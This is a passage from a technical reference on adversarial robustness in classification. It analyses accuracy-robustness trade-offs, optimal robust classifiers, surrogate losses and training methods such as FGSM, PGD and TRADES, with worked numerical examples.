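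The same bound limits how wrong the conjecture could be in this example. Moving the outer means inwards by 0.3 gives a problem with a Bayes risk of 0.484, so no classifier has a robust risk below that. The robust risk of the best interval rule is at most about 0.01 higher than that of the best possible classifier.

If the class centres do not lie on a line, even the Bayes classifier usually has boundaries that are not parallel. Dobriban and colleagues conjecture that for equally common classes centred at the corners of an equilateral triangle, or of any regular polygon, the Bayes classifier is also the best robust one. The shifted-means argument does not prove this either, because in the triangle, matching the robust risk would require shifting each mean by ε/sin 60°, 15% more than the attacker is allowed.

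### Averages allow a narrow middle region

When risk is measured at a single radius ε, a middle region narrower than 2ε has no benefit. A narrower region can help when the risk is an average that gives some weight to smaller radii, because it still protects middle-class examples when the attacker is weak or absent.

In this example, three classes have centres −1, 0 and 1, and the middle class is 0.9 times as common as each outer class. We minimise R(f, 0) + λR(f, ε) over interval rules, with ε = 0.45. With no attacker, the best half-width is 0.5 + ln 0.9 = 0.395, so the middle region is 0.79 wide. This is less than 2ε = 0.9, so an attacker with radius 0.45 can make this rule misclassify every point in the middle class.

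For a region with half-width h up to 0.45, multiplying the two risks by 2.9 (the sum of the relative class sizes) gives

clean: 1.8 Φ(−h) + 2 Φ(h − 1)

robust: 0.9 + 2 Φ(h − 0.55).

Setting the derivative of the weighted sum to zero and dividing by 2φ(h) gives

e^(h − 0.5) + λ e^(0.55h − 0.151) = 0.9.

The left side increases with h, so the equation has at most one solution, and that solution decreases continuously as λ grows. Regions with h above 0.45 are never better, because both risks increase with h there. The solutions are as follows.

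| Weight λ on radius 0.45 | Width of the middle region | Clean risk | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.79 | 0.403 | 0.613 |
| 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.403 | 0.597 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.405 | 0.581 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 | 0.409 | 0.551 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | 0.416 | 0.522 |
| 0.342 or more | 0 | 0.420 | 0.511 |

The middle region shrinks gradually, with no jump, until it disappears when λ reaches about 0.341, which corresponds to an attacker who is present a quarter of the time. But averaging does not always remove jumps. In the earlier example with radius 0.3, the best width still jumps as the middle class becomes more common if λ is large enough, because the weighted sum then behaves almost like the robust risk alone.

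Most rules in the table are not optimal at any single radius. With these class proportions, the best interval rule for a single radius has a middle region only when the radius is at most about 0.057, and that region is between 0.76 and 0.79 wide. For larger radii below 0.5, the best rule has no middle region. A rule with a middle region 0.55 or 0.32 wide is therefore never optimal for a single radius. In the two-Gaussian model, one well-chosen radius can always replace an average over radii below m. With three classes, such a radius may not exist, and then a method that trains against one fixed radius cannot be tuned to give the rule that minimises the average.

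## Trade-offs for general data and flexible classifiers

Outside the Gaussian model, researchers usually cannot write down the best robust classifier. With two classes, though, the size of the trade-off depends largely on how much data lies near the decision boundary, which they can analyse for almost any distribution.

### Robust risk as clean risk plus a boundary term

Let εL_ε(f) be the probability that f is right about an example but an attacker with radius ε can overturn the answer. Then

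R(f, ε) = R(f, 0) + ε L_ε(f).

*The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (Bungert, García Trillos and Murray, 2021) shows that L_ε(f) is a kind of boundary length. It counts negatives in a strip of width ε just outside the region labelled +1, and positives in a strip of the same width just inside it. Dividing the probability of these examples by ε gives the length of the boundary, weighted by the density of the data. Minimising robust risk is therefore the same as minimising clean risk plus a penalty on the boundary, a type of problem familiar from image analysis.

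For a smooth boundary, continuous densities and ℓ2 attacks, L_ε(f) tends to an ordinary weighted length as ε shrinks:

L₀(f) = integral over the boundary of π p₊ + (1 − π) p₋,

where p₊ and p₋ are the densities of the two classes. *Gamma-convergence of a nonlocal perimeter arising in adversarial machine learning* (2022) proves a version of this limit that also covers the minimisers. When several classifiers tie for the lowest clean risk, vanishingly small attacks favour the one with the least boundary. (Under ℓ∞ attacks the strips are wider where the boundary runs diagonally, by a factor of up to √p in p dimensions.)

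In the running example (m = 1, π = 0.2), L₀ is 0.152 for the best rule with no attacker and 0.093 for the best rule at radius 0.5. Both rules have straight boundaries, but the boundary for radius 0.5 lies where there is less data.

The identity also limits what robustness can cost on any data. Let f₀ be the Bayes classifier and f_ε the best classifier at radius ε. Since f_ε has the lower robust risk,

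R(f_ε, 0) − R(f₀, 0) ≤ ε L_ε(f₀) − ε L_ε(f_ε).

The loss of clean accuracy is thus at most the reduction in the boundary term, which cannot exceed the share of examples that the Bayes classifier gets right but an attacker can make it misclassify. In the running example at radius 0.5, the bound is 0.047 and the actual loss is 0.025.

### Averaging the boundary terms

Taking the mean of the identity over a radius distribution Q gives

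R(f, Q) = R(f, 0) + E[ ε L_ε(f) ].

If all radii in Q are small enough for L_ε(f) to be close to L₀(f), this is approximately

R(f, 0) + E[ε] L₀(f).

Two radius distributions with the same small mean therefore give nearly the same objective. Their other features affect it only through terms of order E[ε²].

The effective radii in the Gaussian model show how quickly the other terms fade. The earlier approximation weights each radius by exp(−(m − ε)²/2). For small ε this weight is proportional to about 1 + mε, so the weighted mean becomes

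effective radius ≈ E[ε] + m Var(ε).

When radii 0 and 0.5 were equally likely, the effective radius was 0.295, 18% above the mean. With radii 0 and 0.1, it is 0.0524, only 5% above the mean. This approximation does not depend on class proportions, which could push the effective radius below the mean when positives were very rare.

"Small" here means small compared with the details of the boundary. Suppose the inputs are one-dimensional and f assigns −1 to a pocket of width 0.1 inside a region it labels +1. An attacker with radius ε can make f misclassify negative examples across a total width of min(0.1, 2ε) of the pocket. A fixed radius of 0.05 therefore puts the whole width of 0.1 at risk. A radius of 0 or 0.1 with equal probability has the same mean but puts an average width of only 0.05 at risk.

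### Existence of an optimal classifier

So far we have assumed that some classifier attains the lowest possible robust risk. This needs proof, because a sequence of increasingly complex classifiers could approach it without reaching it. Robust risk itself may be undefined for some classifiers, since the set of points within ε of a badly behaved region may have no well-defined probability.

*On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2021) gives general sufficient conditions for a minimiser to exist when the attacker may make changes of size up to and including ε. It corrects two errors in the theorems of the original conference paper. *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) reports that Pydi and Jog also proved existence for such attacks. Bungert and colleagues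 instead require changes to be strictly smaller than ε. The sets involved then have well-defined probabilities, because any union of open balls is open. Their result covers both finite samples and distributions with densities.

Their existence proof extends to averages over Q. Take a sequence of classifiers whose averaged risk approaches the minimum. Some subsequence converges, in a weak sense, to a random classifier h, which assigns +1 at x with probability h(x). At each radius, the risk of h is no higher than the limit of the risks in the subsequence, and averaging over Q preserves this inequality. The averaged risk of h is therefore at most the minimum. This risk is also the mean of the averaged risks of the deterministic rules f_α, by the identity for random classifiers in the discussion of coin flips. None of these can be below the minimum, so almost all of them attain it.

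The limit determines each region only up to a set of probability zero, and a stray point of the wrong label could still help an attacker. To remove such points, we keep a point in the region only if the region fills almost all of every sufficiently small ball around it. This rule does not depend on ε, so it works for all radii at once.

Another property carries over more directly. If two regions A and B are both optimal at radius ε, then so are their union and their intersection, because

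R(A ∪ B, ε) + R(A ∩ B, ε) ≤ R(A, ε) + R(B, ε).

The inequality holds at every radius and hence for the mean, so unions and intersections of minimisers of R(f, Q) are also minimisers.

### Ties between optimal classifiers

More than one classifier can minimize robust risk, and Frank points out that these classifiers can differ in clean risk. In her example, the inputs lie between −1 and 1. Negatives have density 1/5 between −1/4 and 1/4, and positives have density 3/5 elsewhere, so 90% of the data is positive. The perturbation radius is 1/8.

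| Inputs labelled −1 | Clean risk | Robust risk, ε = 1/8 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| From −1/8 to 1/8 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| From −1/4 to 1/4 | 0 | 0.20 |

The first two rules both minimise robust risk at radius 1/8, where an attacker can make either one misclassify every negative example but no positive one. The second rule has half the clean risk of the first, but minimising robust risk at that radius alone does not favour it. The sum R(f, 0) + λR(f, ε) is lower for the second rule than for the first at every λ, and lower than for the third when λ exceeds 0.5.

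The first two rules are equivalent under Frank's definition of uniqueness. For data with densities and a positive radius, she proves that the optimum is unique in this sense exactly when, for one of the classes, all optimal classifiers have the same error rate under attack. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (2024) notes that this uniqueness can fail at every positive radius even when the Bayes classifier is unique.

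Bungert and colleagues prove that under ℓ2 attacks some optimal classifier has a smooth boundary. Their proof expands a region by ε and then shrinks it by ε, which fills narrow gaps and never raises robust risk at radius ε. This argument does not extend to averages over perturbation sizes, because filling gaps can raise the risk at smaller radii. In the same example, if the middle pocket runs from −0.12 to 0.12, filling it leaves the robust risk unchanged at 0.10 but raises the clean risk from 0.052 to 0.10.

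Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, prove uniqueness when the attacker's gain is reduced by a strictly convex penalty, such as (r/a)² for a change of size r. Their theorem does not by itself settle uniqueness for the averaged robust risk. For deterministic classifiers, the penalized attacker's expected gain equals the averaged risk for some choices of Q. But their classifiers may output probabilities, and the optimal ones vary continuously with the input, so they cannot jump from one label to the other. Against such a classifier, the penalized attacker's gain is generally lower than the averaged risk, and the two problems can have different solutions.

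### How far the robust boundary moves

Morris and colleagues measure how far the best robust boundary lies from the Bayes boundary. They assume that the class densities, weighted by class frequency, are continuous and never both zero. They also assume that, near the Bayes boundary, the densities change at a bounded rate and their difference grows at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary.

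Under these conditions, the two boundaries are at most a constant times √ε apart within any bounded region if the Bayes boundary is Lipschitz, which allows corners but not cusps. If the Bayes boundary's direction also changes at a bounded rate, the distance is at most a constant times ε. The theorem holds for every norm, but the kind of smoothness it needs depends on the norm. Under ℓ∞ attacks, for example, a cube counts as smooth. An earlier bound by two of the three researchers was of order ε^(1/(p+2)), where p is the dimension. Ignoring constants, this is 0.68 in ten dimensions at ε = 0.01, compared with 0.1 and 0.01 for the new bounds.

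The two powers come from the size of the ball used in the proof. Suppose the robust region labelled +1 extends a distance D beyond the Bayes region. Relabelling a ball of radius s around the furthest point as −1 gains an amount proportional to D per unit of volume, because negatives outnumber positives there. But the attacker puts positives at risk in a slightly larger ball, which adds a loss per unit of volume proportional to ε/s. The original region can be optimal only if the gain does not exceed the loss, so D is at most of the order of ε/s. Near a corner, the ball is sure to avoid the Bayes region only if its radius is at most proportional to D, which gives D² ≤ constant × ε. Near a smooth boundary, the ball can have a fixed size, which gives D ≤ constant × ε.

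A right-angled corner in the boundary illustrates the slower rate. Rounding it off at scale s shortens the boundary by an amount proportional to s, which reduces the boundary term in proportion to εs. It also adds clean error proportional to s³, because the area removed is proportional to s² and the density difference there is proportional to s. The best s is therefore proportional to √ε, and the added clean error is proportional to ε^(3/2).

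The theorem concerns distances, but a bound on clean risk follows for smooth boundaries. Relabelling a thin piece at distance u from the Bayes boundary adds clean errors roughly proportional to u. Adding these up over a strip of width ε gives a total of order ε². Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues found the same order for balanced Gaussian classes. (Because the relabelled ball depends on ε, the proof does not directly cover averages over Q.)

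For a classifier fitted to n examples, Morris and colleagues obtain the same rates with high probability, provided n is large enough. In the smooth case, n must be slightly above the order of ε^(−2p). With p = 10 features and ε = 0.1, that means about 10²⁰ examples, ignoring constants and logarithms. They expect the true requirement to be nearer ε^(−p), which in this example is still about 10¹⁰ examples.

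### The best rates under a limit on clean risk

Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, study what any learning method can guarantee from n examples when the distribution is unknown. They measure robust excess risk against the clean Bayes risk, so it includes the cost that no classifier can avoid. For every classifier it lies between one half and the whole of

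(clean excess risk) + P( f gives both labels within ε of x ),

and taking means over Q extends these bounds to averaged risk.

They assume that inputs fill a unit cube with a density bounded above and away from zero. Two numbers describe the difficulty of the problem. The smoothness β limits how fast the probability of a positive label can change with the input. The margin exponent α limits how much data has nearly even odds, since the share of inputs whose probability is within t of one half is at most a constant times t^α. The attacks are ℓ2 attacks. If αβ < 1 and β is the same for every feature, the best guaranteed robust excess risk has the order

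n^(−β(1+α)/(2β+p)) + ε^(β(1+α)/(β+1)).

The first term is the ordinary cost of learning from a finite sample. The second remains even when the distribution is known, because it comes from small fluctuations in the odds. Where the odds cross one half within a stretch of width h, a classifier can ignore the crossing, at a cost in clean errors of about h^(β+1), or follow it and give the attacker a boundary worth about ε. The worst distributions have many fluctuations at the scale where these costs are equal. (If smoothness differs between features, the least smooth one determines the power of ε.)

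Zhang and colleagues then require the expected clean excess risk to stay within a budget b for every distribution in the class. For β at most 1 and αβ < 1, they find how the best robust rate depends on b. With one feature, β = 1 and α = 1/2, the attack term has these orders:

| Clean budget b | Attack term | Example with ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to ε^1.5 | ε^0.5 | 0.1 for b up to 0.001 |
| Between | ε b^(−1/3) | 0.046 for b = 0.01 |
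| Above ε^0.75 | ε^0.75 | 0.032 for b above 0.032 |

The numbers ignore constants. Tightening the clean budget from about 3% to 0.1% roughly triples the attack term.

A method with the best clean rate must keep b near the first term of the sum above. When ε is much larger than n^(−(β+1)/(2β+p)) but still tends to zero, such a method cannot also achieve the best robust rate. In the one-feature case, this range starts at n^(−2/3), or about 0.002 for 10,000 examples. At ε = n^(−1/2), the best robust rate is n^(−3/8), but a method with the best clean rate can guarantee only n^(−1/3). This is larger by a factor of n^(1/24), which is only about 1.8 at a million examples.

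The trade-off theorem is consistent with the result of Morris and colleagues. Their conditions make the odds cross one half at a steady rate, which corresponds to α = β = 1 near the boundary. The theorem requires αβ < 1, so it does not cover this borderline case. It also concerns the worst distribution at each radius, whereas Morris and colleagues fix a distribution and let the radius shrink.

Zhang and colleagues also propose a method that fits local polynomials and chooses the amount of smoothing by robust error on held-out data. They compared it with two standard ways of training robust neural networks, using 569 breast-tumour cases with three features scaled to [0, 1]. They trained every method for the single radius 0.08, then averaged test error over 17 equally spaced radii from 0 to 0.08. This average is a robust risk with a nearly uniform Q. It was 0.064 for their method and 0.068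 and 0.070 for the neural networks.

### Is the trade-off inherent?

Morris and colleagues contrast their theorem with impossibility results for simple classifiers. They cite Nakkiran, who constructed a problem in which every linear classifier with clean risk near zero has robust risk near one. Nakkiran concluded that robustness conflicts with simplicity, and that a richer family of classifiers could avoid the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy.

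Three equally likely points show how this can happen. The positive examples are at (−2, 0) and (2, 0), the negative one is at (0, −0.2), and the ℓ2 attacks have radius 0.5. A line that separates the classes has to pass between the negative point and the segment joining the positives, which are 0.2 apart. It therefore comes within 0.4 of every point, and its robust risk is 1. A linear rule that misclassifies one positive example can classify the other two points correctly even under attack, so its clean and robust risks are both 1/3. The trade-off comes entirely from restricting the classifier to straight boundaries, because the opposite classes are 2.01 apart and a rule that copies the label of the nearest point has zero risk with and without the attack.

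Other trade-offs persist whichever classifier is used. Unequal class sizes caused such a trade-off in the Gaussian model, and weak features can cause a much larger one. Morris and colleagues describe a construction by Tsipras and colleagues as a result about linear classifiers, but Zhang and colleagues describe it without that restriction. The argument for this type of problem does not require the classifier to be linear.

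Suppose the classes are balanced and one strong feature equals the label, +1 or −1, with probability 0.95. There are also 900 weak features, each normal with variance 1 and mean 0.1 times the label. An ℓ∞ attacker with radius 0.2 can reverse the mean of every weak feature. The weak features of an attacked negative example then have the same distribution as those of an unaltered positive one, and only the strong feature distinguishes them. Any set of inputs is therefore at most 0.95/0.05 = 19 times as likely for attacked negatives as for unaltered positives. When f answers −1, it is right about the attacked negative but would be wrong about the positive. Applying the same argument to the other class gives

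robust accuracy ≤ 19 × clean risk.

A classifier can reach a clean risk of 0.13% using only the weak features, but any classifier that accurate is right on at most 2.6% of examples under attack. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack. More data or a larger network cannot remove this trade-off.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy versus Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues found that pictures with different labels in common image collections were generally more than twice the usual attack radius apart. If this holds for the whole distribution, a rule that chooses the nearest class makes no errors at any radius up to the usual one, so its averaged risk is zero for every Q on that range. They attributed the observed trade-off to training methods that fail to find such a rule.

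Distances within a sample cannot establish that the whole distribution is separated, since a new picture may lie closer to the other class. Even if the classes are separated, a network may not be able to make use of the separation. In 2022, Li, Jin and colleagues proved that for some well-separated data, a standard type of network cannot be robust on new examples unless its size grows exponentially with the number of features.

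The evidence on separation suggests that much of the gap on image collections comes from limited data and the classifiers in use. The theorems give less reason to expect the gap to be easy to close, because they may require networks far too large to build or samples far too large to collect.

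## Training with several perturbation sizes

Robust risk jumps as a classifier's weights change, so people usually minimise a surrogate loss, a smoother function that is large when errors are likely. We can work out the exact effect of averaging a surrogate over perturbation sizes for linear classifiers, but the evidence for neural networks comes from experiments.

### Convex losses under averaging

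Call y(w·x − c) the margin of an example, which is positive when the linear rule is right. Common surrogates ℓ are decreasing functions of the margin r, such as the hinge loss max(0, 1 − r), the logistic loss ln(1 + e^(−r)) and the exponential loss e^(−r). An attacker with radius ε can lower the margin by ε‖w‖\*, so the worst-case loss is

ℓ( y(w·x − c) − ε‖w‖\* ).

The reduced margin is a concave function of w and c, because norms are convex. As Dobriban and colleagues note, a decreasing convex function of a concave function is convex. An average of convex functions is also convex, so the surrogate averaged over any Q has no local minima that are not global. (The averaged error rate has no such guarantee, and in the Gaussian model it can have two separate minima when some radii exceed m.)

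Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived this worst-case loss for logistic regression under ℓ∞ attacks. They compare it with the usual ℓ1 penalty on the weights, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss. In the worst-case loss, ε‖w‖₁ appears inside ℓ, so it has little effect on examples with a large margin. (Their printed formula also multiplies ε‖w‖₁ by the label, which would make attacks on negative examples reduce the loss.)

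With the linear loss ℓ(r) = −r, the averaged loss is

−E[ y(w·x − c) ] + E[ε] ‖w‖\*.

For ℓ∞ attacks, with c fixed at zero and ‖w‖₂ at most 1, Dobriban and colleagues show that the best weights at a single radius ε are proportional to η_ε(μ̂), where μ̂ is the average of yx over the training examples and η_ε is soft-thresholding at ε. When the risk is averaged over radii drawn from Q, we replace ε by the mean of Q, so the best weights depend on Q only through its mean.

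If ℓ is curved, the spread of Q matters too. Jensen's inequality gives, for every example and every w,

E[ ℓ(r − ε‖w‖\*) ] ≥ ℓ( r − E[ε]‖w‖\* ), with the mean taken over ε.

For a smooth loss and a narrow distribution Q of radii, the average loss over Q exceeds the loss at the mean radius by about ½ ℓ″ Var(ε) ‖w‖\*², where ℓ″ is the second derivative at the margin reduced by the mean radius. Varying the radius therefore penalizes large weights, mostly through examples where the loss curves strongly. The average error rate, however, can be lower than the error rate at the mean radius. If every example is correctly classified and lies 0.2 from the boundary, radii of 0 and 0.5 with equal probability give an average error rate of 0.5, while the mean radius of 0.25 gives an error rate of 1.

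The exponential loss shows how this changes the classifier. For balanced Gaussian classes with identity covariance and ℓ∞ attacks, its mean at radius ε is

exp( −w·μ + ‖w‖₂²/2 + ε‖w‖₁ ).

Averaging over Q and setting the derivative to zero gives w = η_τ(μ), where

τ = E[ ε exp(ε‖w‖₁) ] / E[ exp(ε‖w‖₁) ].

The weights are again the soft-thresholded means, but the amount subtracted is now a weighted average of the radii in which larger radii get more weight. The next table shows the result for the earlier example with one strong feature x₁ and 900 weak ones. The radius is 0 or 0.1 with equal probability, and T is the rescaled sum of the weak features.

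| What the linear rule minimises | Amount subtracted from each mean | Weight on T relative to x₁ | Clean risk | Robust risk, ε = 0.1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear loss | 0.050 | 1.58 | 0.001 | 0.315 | 0.158 |
| Exponential loss | 0.083 | 0.55 | 0.010 | 0.215 | 0.113 |
| Error rate | 0.087 | 0.43 | 0.017 | 0.204 | 0.111 |

At the mean radius of 0.05, the weak features are still very informative, so the linear loss gives them a large weight. Half of the attackers can cancel these features completely, and the resulting rule does badly against those attackers. The exponential loss comes close to the best linear rule because it rises steeply in that case.

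### When the surrogate finds the best classifier

Theorem 7.1 of Dobriban and colleagues shows that, for a single radius in the two-Gaussian model with the threshold fixed at zero, minimising any strictly decreasing surrogate gives the weights with the lowest robust risk. This is because y(w·x) is normal with mean w·μ and standard deviation ‖w‖₂, and the attack lowers its mean by ε‖w‖\*. For any given ‖w‖₂, the surrogate and the error rate are therefore both lowest when w·μ − ε‖w‖\* is largest.

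This also holds for averages over radii if one direction is best at every radius, as under ℓ2 attacks on round classes. If the best direction changes with the radius, different losses can lead to different compromises between radii, as the table shows.

The theorem also covers an adjustable threshold c, but the proof of this part requires both a convex loss and balanced classes, while the theorem assumes only one of the two. According to the theorem, minimising over w and c together still gives a threshold of zero under either condition. If that were true, convex surrogates would always give the wrong threshold for unequal classes, where the best threshold is not zero. The proof averages over the label with Jensen's inequality, which requires a convex loss, and drops a term proportional to E[y], which is zero only for balanced classes.

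The logistic loss is a counterexample for unequal classes. With no attacker, the log-odds of the positive class minimise it. For round Gaussian classes these are 2μ·x − q, so the threshold is the Bayes threshold, not zero. With an attacker, we can reuse the shifted-means argument. The attacker can move each class centre inwards by the best permitted shift z, so the worst-case logistic loss of any classifier is at least its ordinary loss on the shifted classes. The score 2(μ − z)·x − q minimises that ordinary loss, and its sign is the optimal robust rule. Since the shift is also the worst attack on that score, no classifier has a lower worst-case logistic loss.

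Minimising the logistic loss therefore gives the best robust rule at any single radius below m, whatever the class proportions. In the running example (m = 1, π = 0.2), it gives the correct threshold of 1.386 at radius 0.5. The exponential loss does the same, because its minimiser is half the log-odds. When the radius is 0 or 0.5 with equal probability, minimising the averaged exponential loss gives a threshold of 0.981, while minimising the averaged error rate gives 0.984.

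The hinge loss does worse. With no attacker, solving its optimality conditions numerically gives a threshold of 0.72 instead of 0.693. At radius 0.5, its minimiser has zero weight on the input and labels everything −1, with a robust risk of 0.200 instead of 0.186. All these losses are convex, so convexity alone does not determine whether a surrogate works.

The good results for the logistic and exponential losses also depend on the data being Gaussian. Dohmatob (2024), in *Consistent Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, cites a theorem of Bao and colleagues that no convex surrogate leads to the best robust linear classifier for every distribution. Dohmatob instead smooths the error count. With w scaled so that ‖w‖\* = 1, an example counts as an error at radius ε if its margin is at most ε. He replaces this step function with a smooth curve of width h.

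This smoothing is itself an average over radii. If the curve comes from a normal distribution, the smoothed loss is the probability that a radius drawn from N(ε, h²) is at least as large as the margin. Some of these radii are negative, so a slightly wrong answer gets partial credit. The ramp loss is the same kind of average with a uniform distribution. Dohmatob notes that a small h barely changes the minimum but leaves a rough function to minimise, while a very large h makes the problem easy but destroys the information in the data. The smoothed loss is not convex, so his algorithm is guaranteed only to reach a stationary point, although in all his experiments that point was the global minimum.

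### One sample for every radius

A learner minimises risk on a finite sample, so the sample risk has to be close to the true risk. Theorem 8.2 of Dobriban and colleagues shows that, with high probability, the sample and true robust risks differ by at most a constant times √(p/n) for all linear classifiers at once, where p is the number of inputs and n is the number of examples. This holds for any distribution of the inputs.

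The theorem is stated for one radius, but its proof covers all radii. An attack can make a linear rule misclassify a positive example when w·x is below c + ε‖w‖\*, and a negative one when w·x is at least c − ε‖w‖\*. Each condition defines a half-space, and changing ε only shifts its boundary. If the sample frequencies of all half-spaces are close to their true probabilities, then the empirical robust risk is close to the true robust risk for every w, c and ε simultaneously.

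If the two risks differ by at most δ at every radius, their averages over Q also differ by at most δ. The linear rule with the lowest averaged risk on the sample is therefore within 2δ of the best linear rule. Evaluators can choose Q after seeing the data because the bound holds for every Q at once.

Dohmatob proves a rate of √(p/n), up to a logarithmic factor, for his smoothed method. The rate holds uniformly over all radii, but the method fits a separate classifier for each one. The proof assumes that no linear rule has margins concentrated at a single value, which is true if the inputs of each class have a density.

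For one-dimensional data, Theorem 8.3 of Dobriban and colleagues gives a rate of k/√n for classifiers whose regions are unions of at most 2k intervals. An expanded interval is still an interval, so the proof also works for every radius at once. It does not extend to flexible classifiers in many dimensions. Dobriban and colleagues cite a result that expanding the regions of a family of limited complexity can produce a family of unlimited complexity, in the technical sense such proofs use.

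### Equal weights on clean and attacked examples

Calculating the worst change to a neural network's input exactly is generally impractical, so training relies on approximate attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss, according to the gradient at the original image. The method finds the exact worst ℓ∞ change for a linear classifier but only an approximate one for a network.

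Their training loss is α times the loss on the clean image plus 1 − α times the loss on the attacked image, with α = 0.5. In this reference's notation, it is the surrogate version of R(f, 0) + λR(f, ε) with λ = 1. They tried no other value of α because this first guess worked well enough.

On MNIST, with pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.25, training on attacked examples reduced the error rate under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Clean error also fell, from 0.94% to 0.84% for the original network and from 1.14% to an average of 0.78% over five runs for a larger one. As in linear regression with little data, training on attacked examples can lower both clean and robust risk, here by reducing overfitting.

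Goodfellow and colleagues also trained networks on random noise. The error rate under attack was still 86.2% when they randomly added or subtracted 0.25 at each pixel, and 90.4% when they drew the noise uniformly from [−0.25, 0.25]. As in the Gaussian model, robustness to random directions gave almost no protection against the worst direction.

### Drawing the radius at random

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, trained on ImageNet photographs with a range of perturbation sizes ε, measured in steps of the 0 to 255 colour scale. In each batch of 32 images, they replaced 16 with attacked versions and gave each attacked image 0.3 times the weight of a clean one, so attacked images made up about 23% of the total weight.

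For each attacked image, they drew ε independently as the absolute value of a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 8, truncated at 16. The mean ε was about 5.8. They randomized ε because networks trained with a fixed ε became robust only to that value.

This failure is puzzling, because a network that withstands every change up to 8 steps also withstands every change up to 4. The likely cause is that Kurakin and colleagues trained with an attack that takes a single gradient step and always tests a point at the full distance. A network can learn to classify that point correctly and still misclassify points closer to the original image.

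Later work observed this directly. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) tested networks with 20%, 60% and 100% of the gradient-sign step used in training. After a sudden collapse over about one pass through the data, the shorter steps caused more errors than the full one. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) describes the same distortion of the decision boundary and reports that a larger training radius did not improve two common single-step methods.

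Choosing the radius at random prevents the network from adapting to a single perturbation size, but it does not strengthen a weak attack. The table gives the percentage accuracy of Kurakin and colleagues' networks. Both attacks steer the image towards the label to which the network assigns the lowest probability.

| Training | Attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | One step | 30.8 | 27.2 | 27.2 | 29.5 |
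| Random radii | One step | 73.5 | 74.0 | 74.5 | 73.9 |
| Standard | Many small steps | 23.3 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Random radii | Many small steps | 29.1 | 7.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

Clean accuracy fell from 78.4% to 77.6%. The trained network was nearly as accurate against single-step attacks as on clean images, but its accuracy against these attacks rose slightly as the radius grew from 2 to 8. Robust accuracy cannot rise with the radius, so the single-step figures do not measure it. The network was almost as vulnerable as before to attacks that take many small steps.

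Kurakin and colleagues found a related problem, which they called label leaking. When the attack used the true label, networks became more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, because the attack's simple, predictable change revealed the label. They recommended attacks that do not use the true label.

Training with attacks that need little compute can still fail at large radii. *SORA* (2026) compares fast training methods on CIFAR-10 and measures their accuracy under a ten-step attack. The accuracy of one method, ATAS, fell from 41.9% with a training radius of 8/255 to 12.1% with 12/255. Another, MultiGrad, reached 36.7% at 12/255 but fell to 0% at 16/255. *SORA* also introduces a method with an adaptive step size, which reached 27.1% at 16/255 with a clean accuracy of 67.7%.

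### TRADES and the meaning of its weight

*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) is the usual stronger attack. It takes many small steps that raise the loss, and whenever a step leaves the permitted ball, it moves the image back to the nearest point inside. TRADES, the method proposed in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, uses this kind of search to look for the change that moves the network's output furthest from its output on the clean image, regardless of the true label. The search starts from a slightly noisy copy because the difference between the two outputs has zero gradient at the clean image.

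The training loss is the ordinary loss on the clean image plus β times the difference between the two outputs. (The paper writes the weight as 1/λ.) The idea comes from splitting robust risk into clean risk and a boundary term. In terms of error rates, the objective is

R(f, 0) + β[ R(f, ε) − R(f, 0) ] = (1 − β)R(f, 0) + βR(f, ε).

For β between 0 and 1, this objective is the robust risk averaged over a radius that is ε with probability β and 0 otherwise. At β = 1, it is plain robust risk. When β is above 1, clean risk has a negative weight, so no radius distribution Q gives this objective. In the running example with ε = 0.5 and β = 6, always outputting −1 would minimise the objective, because a constant rule has no decision boundary.

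The paper nevertheless recommends β between 1 and 10, and its experiments support larger weights. The next table shows percentage accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks of radius 0.031 (about 8/255) on CIFAR-10 and 0.1 on MNIST.

| Weight β | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | MNIST, clean | MNIST, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 | 99.41 | 91.09 |
| 0.4 | 87.91 | 41.50 | 99.35 | 93.21 |
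| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 | 99.28 | 94.75 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 | 99.29 | 95.45 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 | 99.16 | 95.65 |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack is 6 points higher at β = 5 than at β = 1, although it would be highest at β = 1 if the surrogate loss behaved like the error rates. The surrogate loss measures how much the output moves, even when the label stays the same, so β does not translate directly into a weight on error rates. The paper uses β partly to make up for looseness in the bound that connects the surrogate loss to the error rates.

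With a larger network on CIFAR-10, TRADES reached 88.6% accuracy on clean images and 49.1% under attack at β = 1, and 84.9% and 56.6% at β = 6. The comparable figures for training on PGD attacks alone were 87.3% and 47.0%.

### The weight as an input to the network

Each point on such a trade-off curve requires a new training run. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020) avoid this in *Once-for-All Adversarial Training* by making the weight, λ, an input to the network. Their loss is (1 − λ) times the clean loss plus λ times the attacked loss, with the radius fixed at 8/255. For each training example, they draw λ at random from 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1, and use that value both in the loss and as an input.

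The network receives λ as a long vector. After each normalisation layer, small additional networks convert this vector into a multiplier and an offset for every feature channel. After training, a user can trade accuracy against robustness by changing λ.

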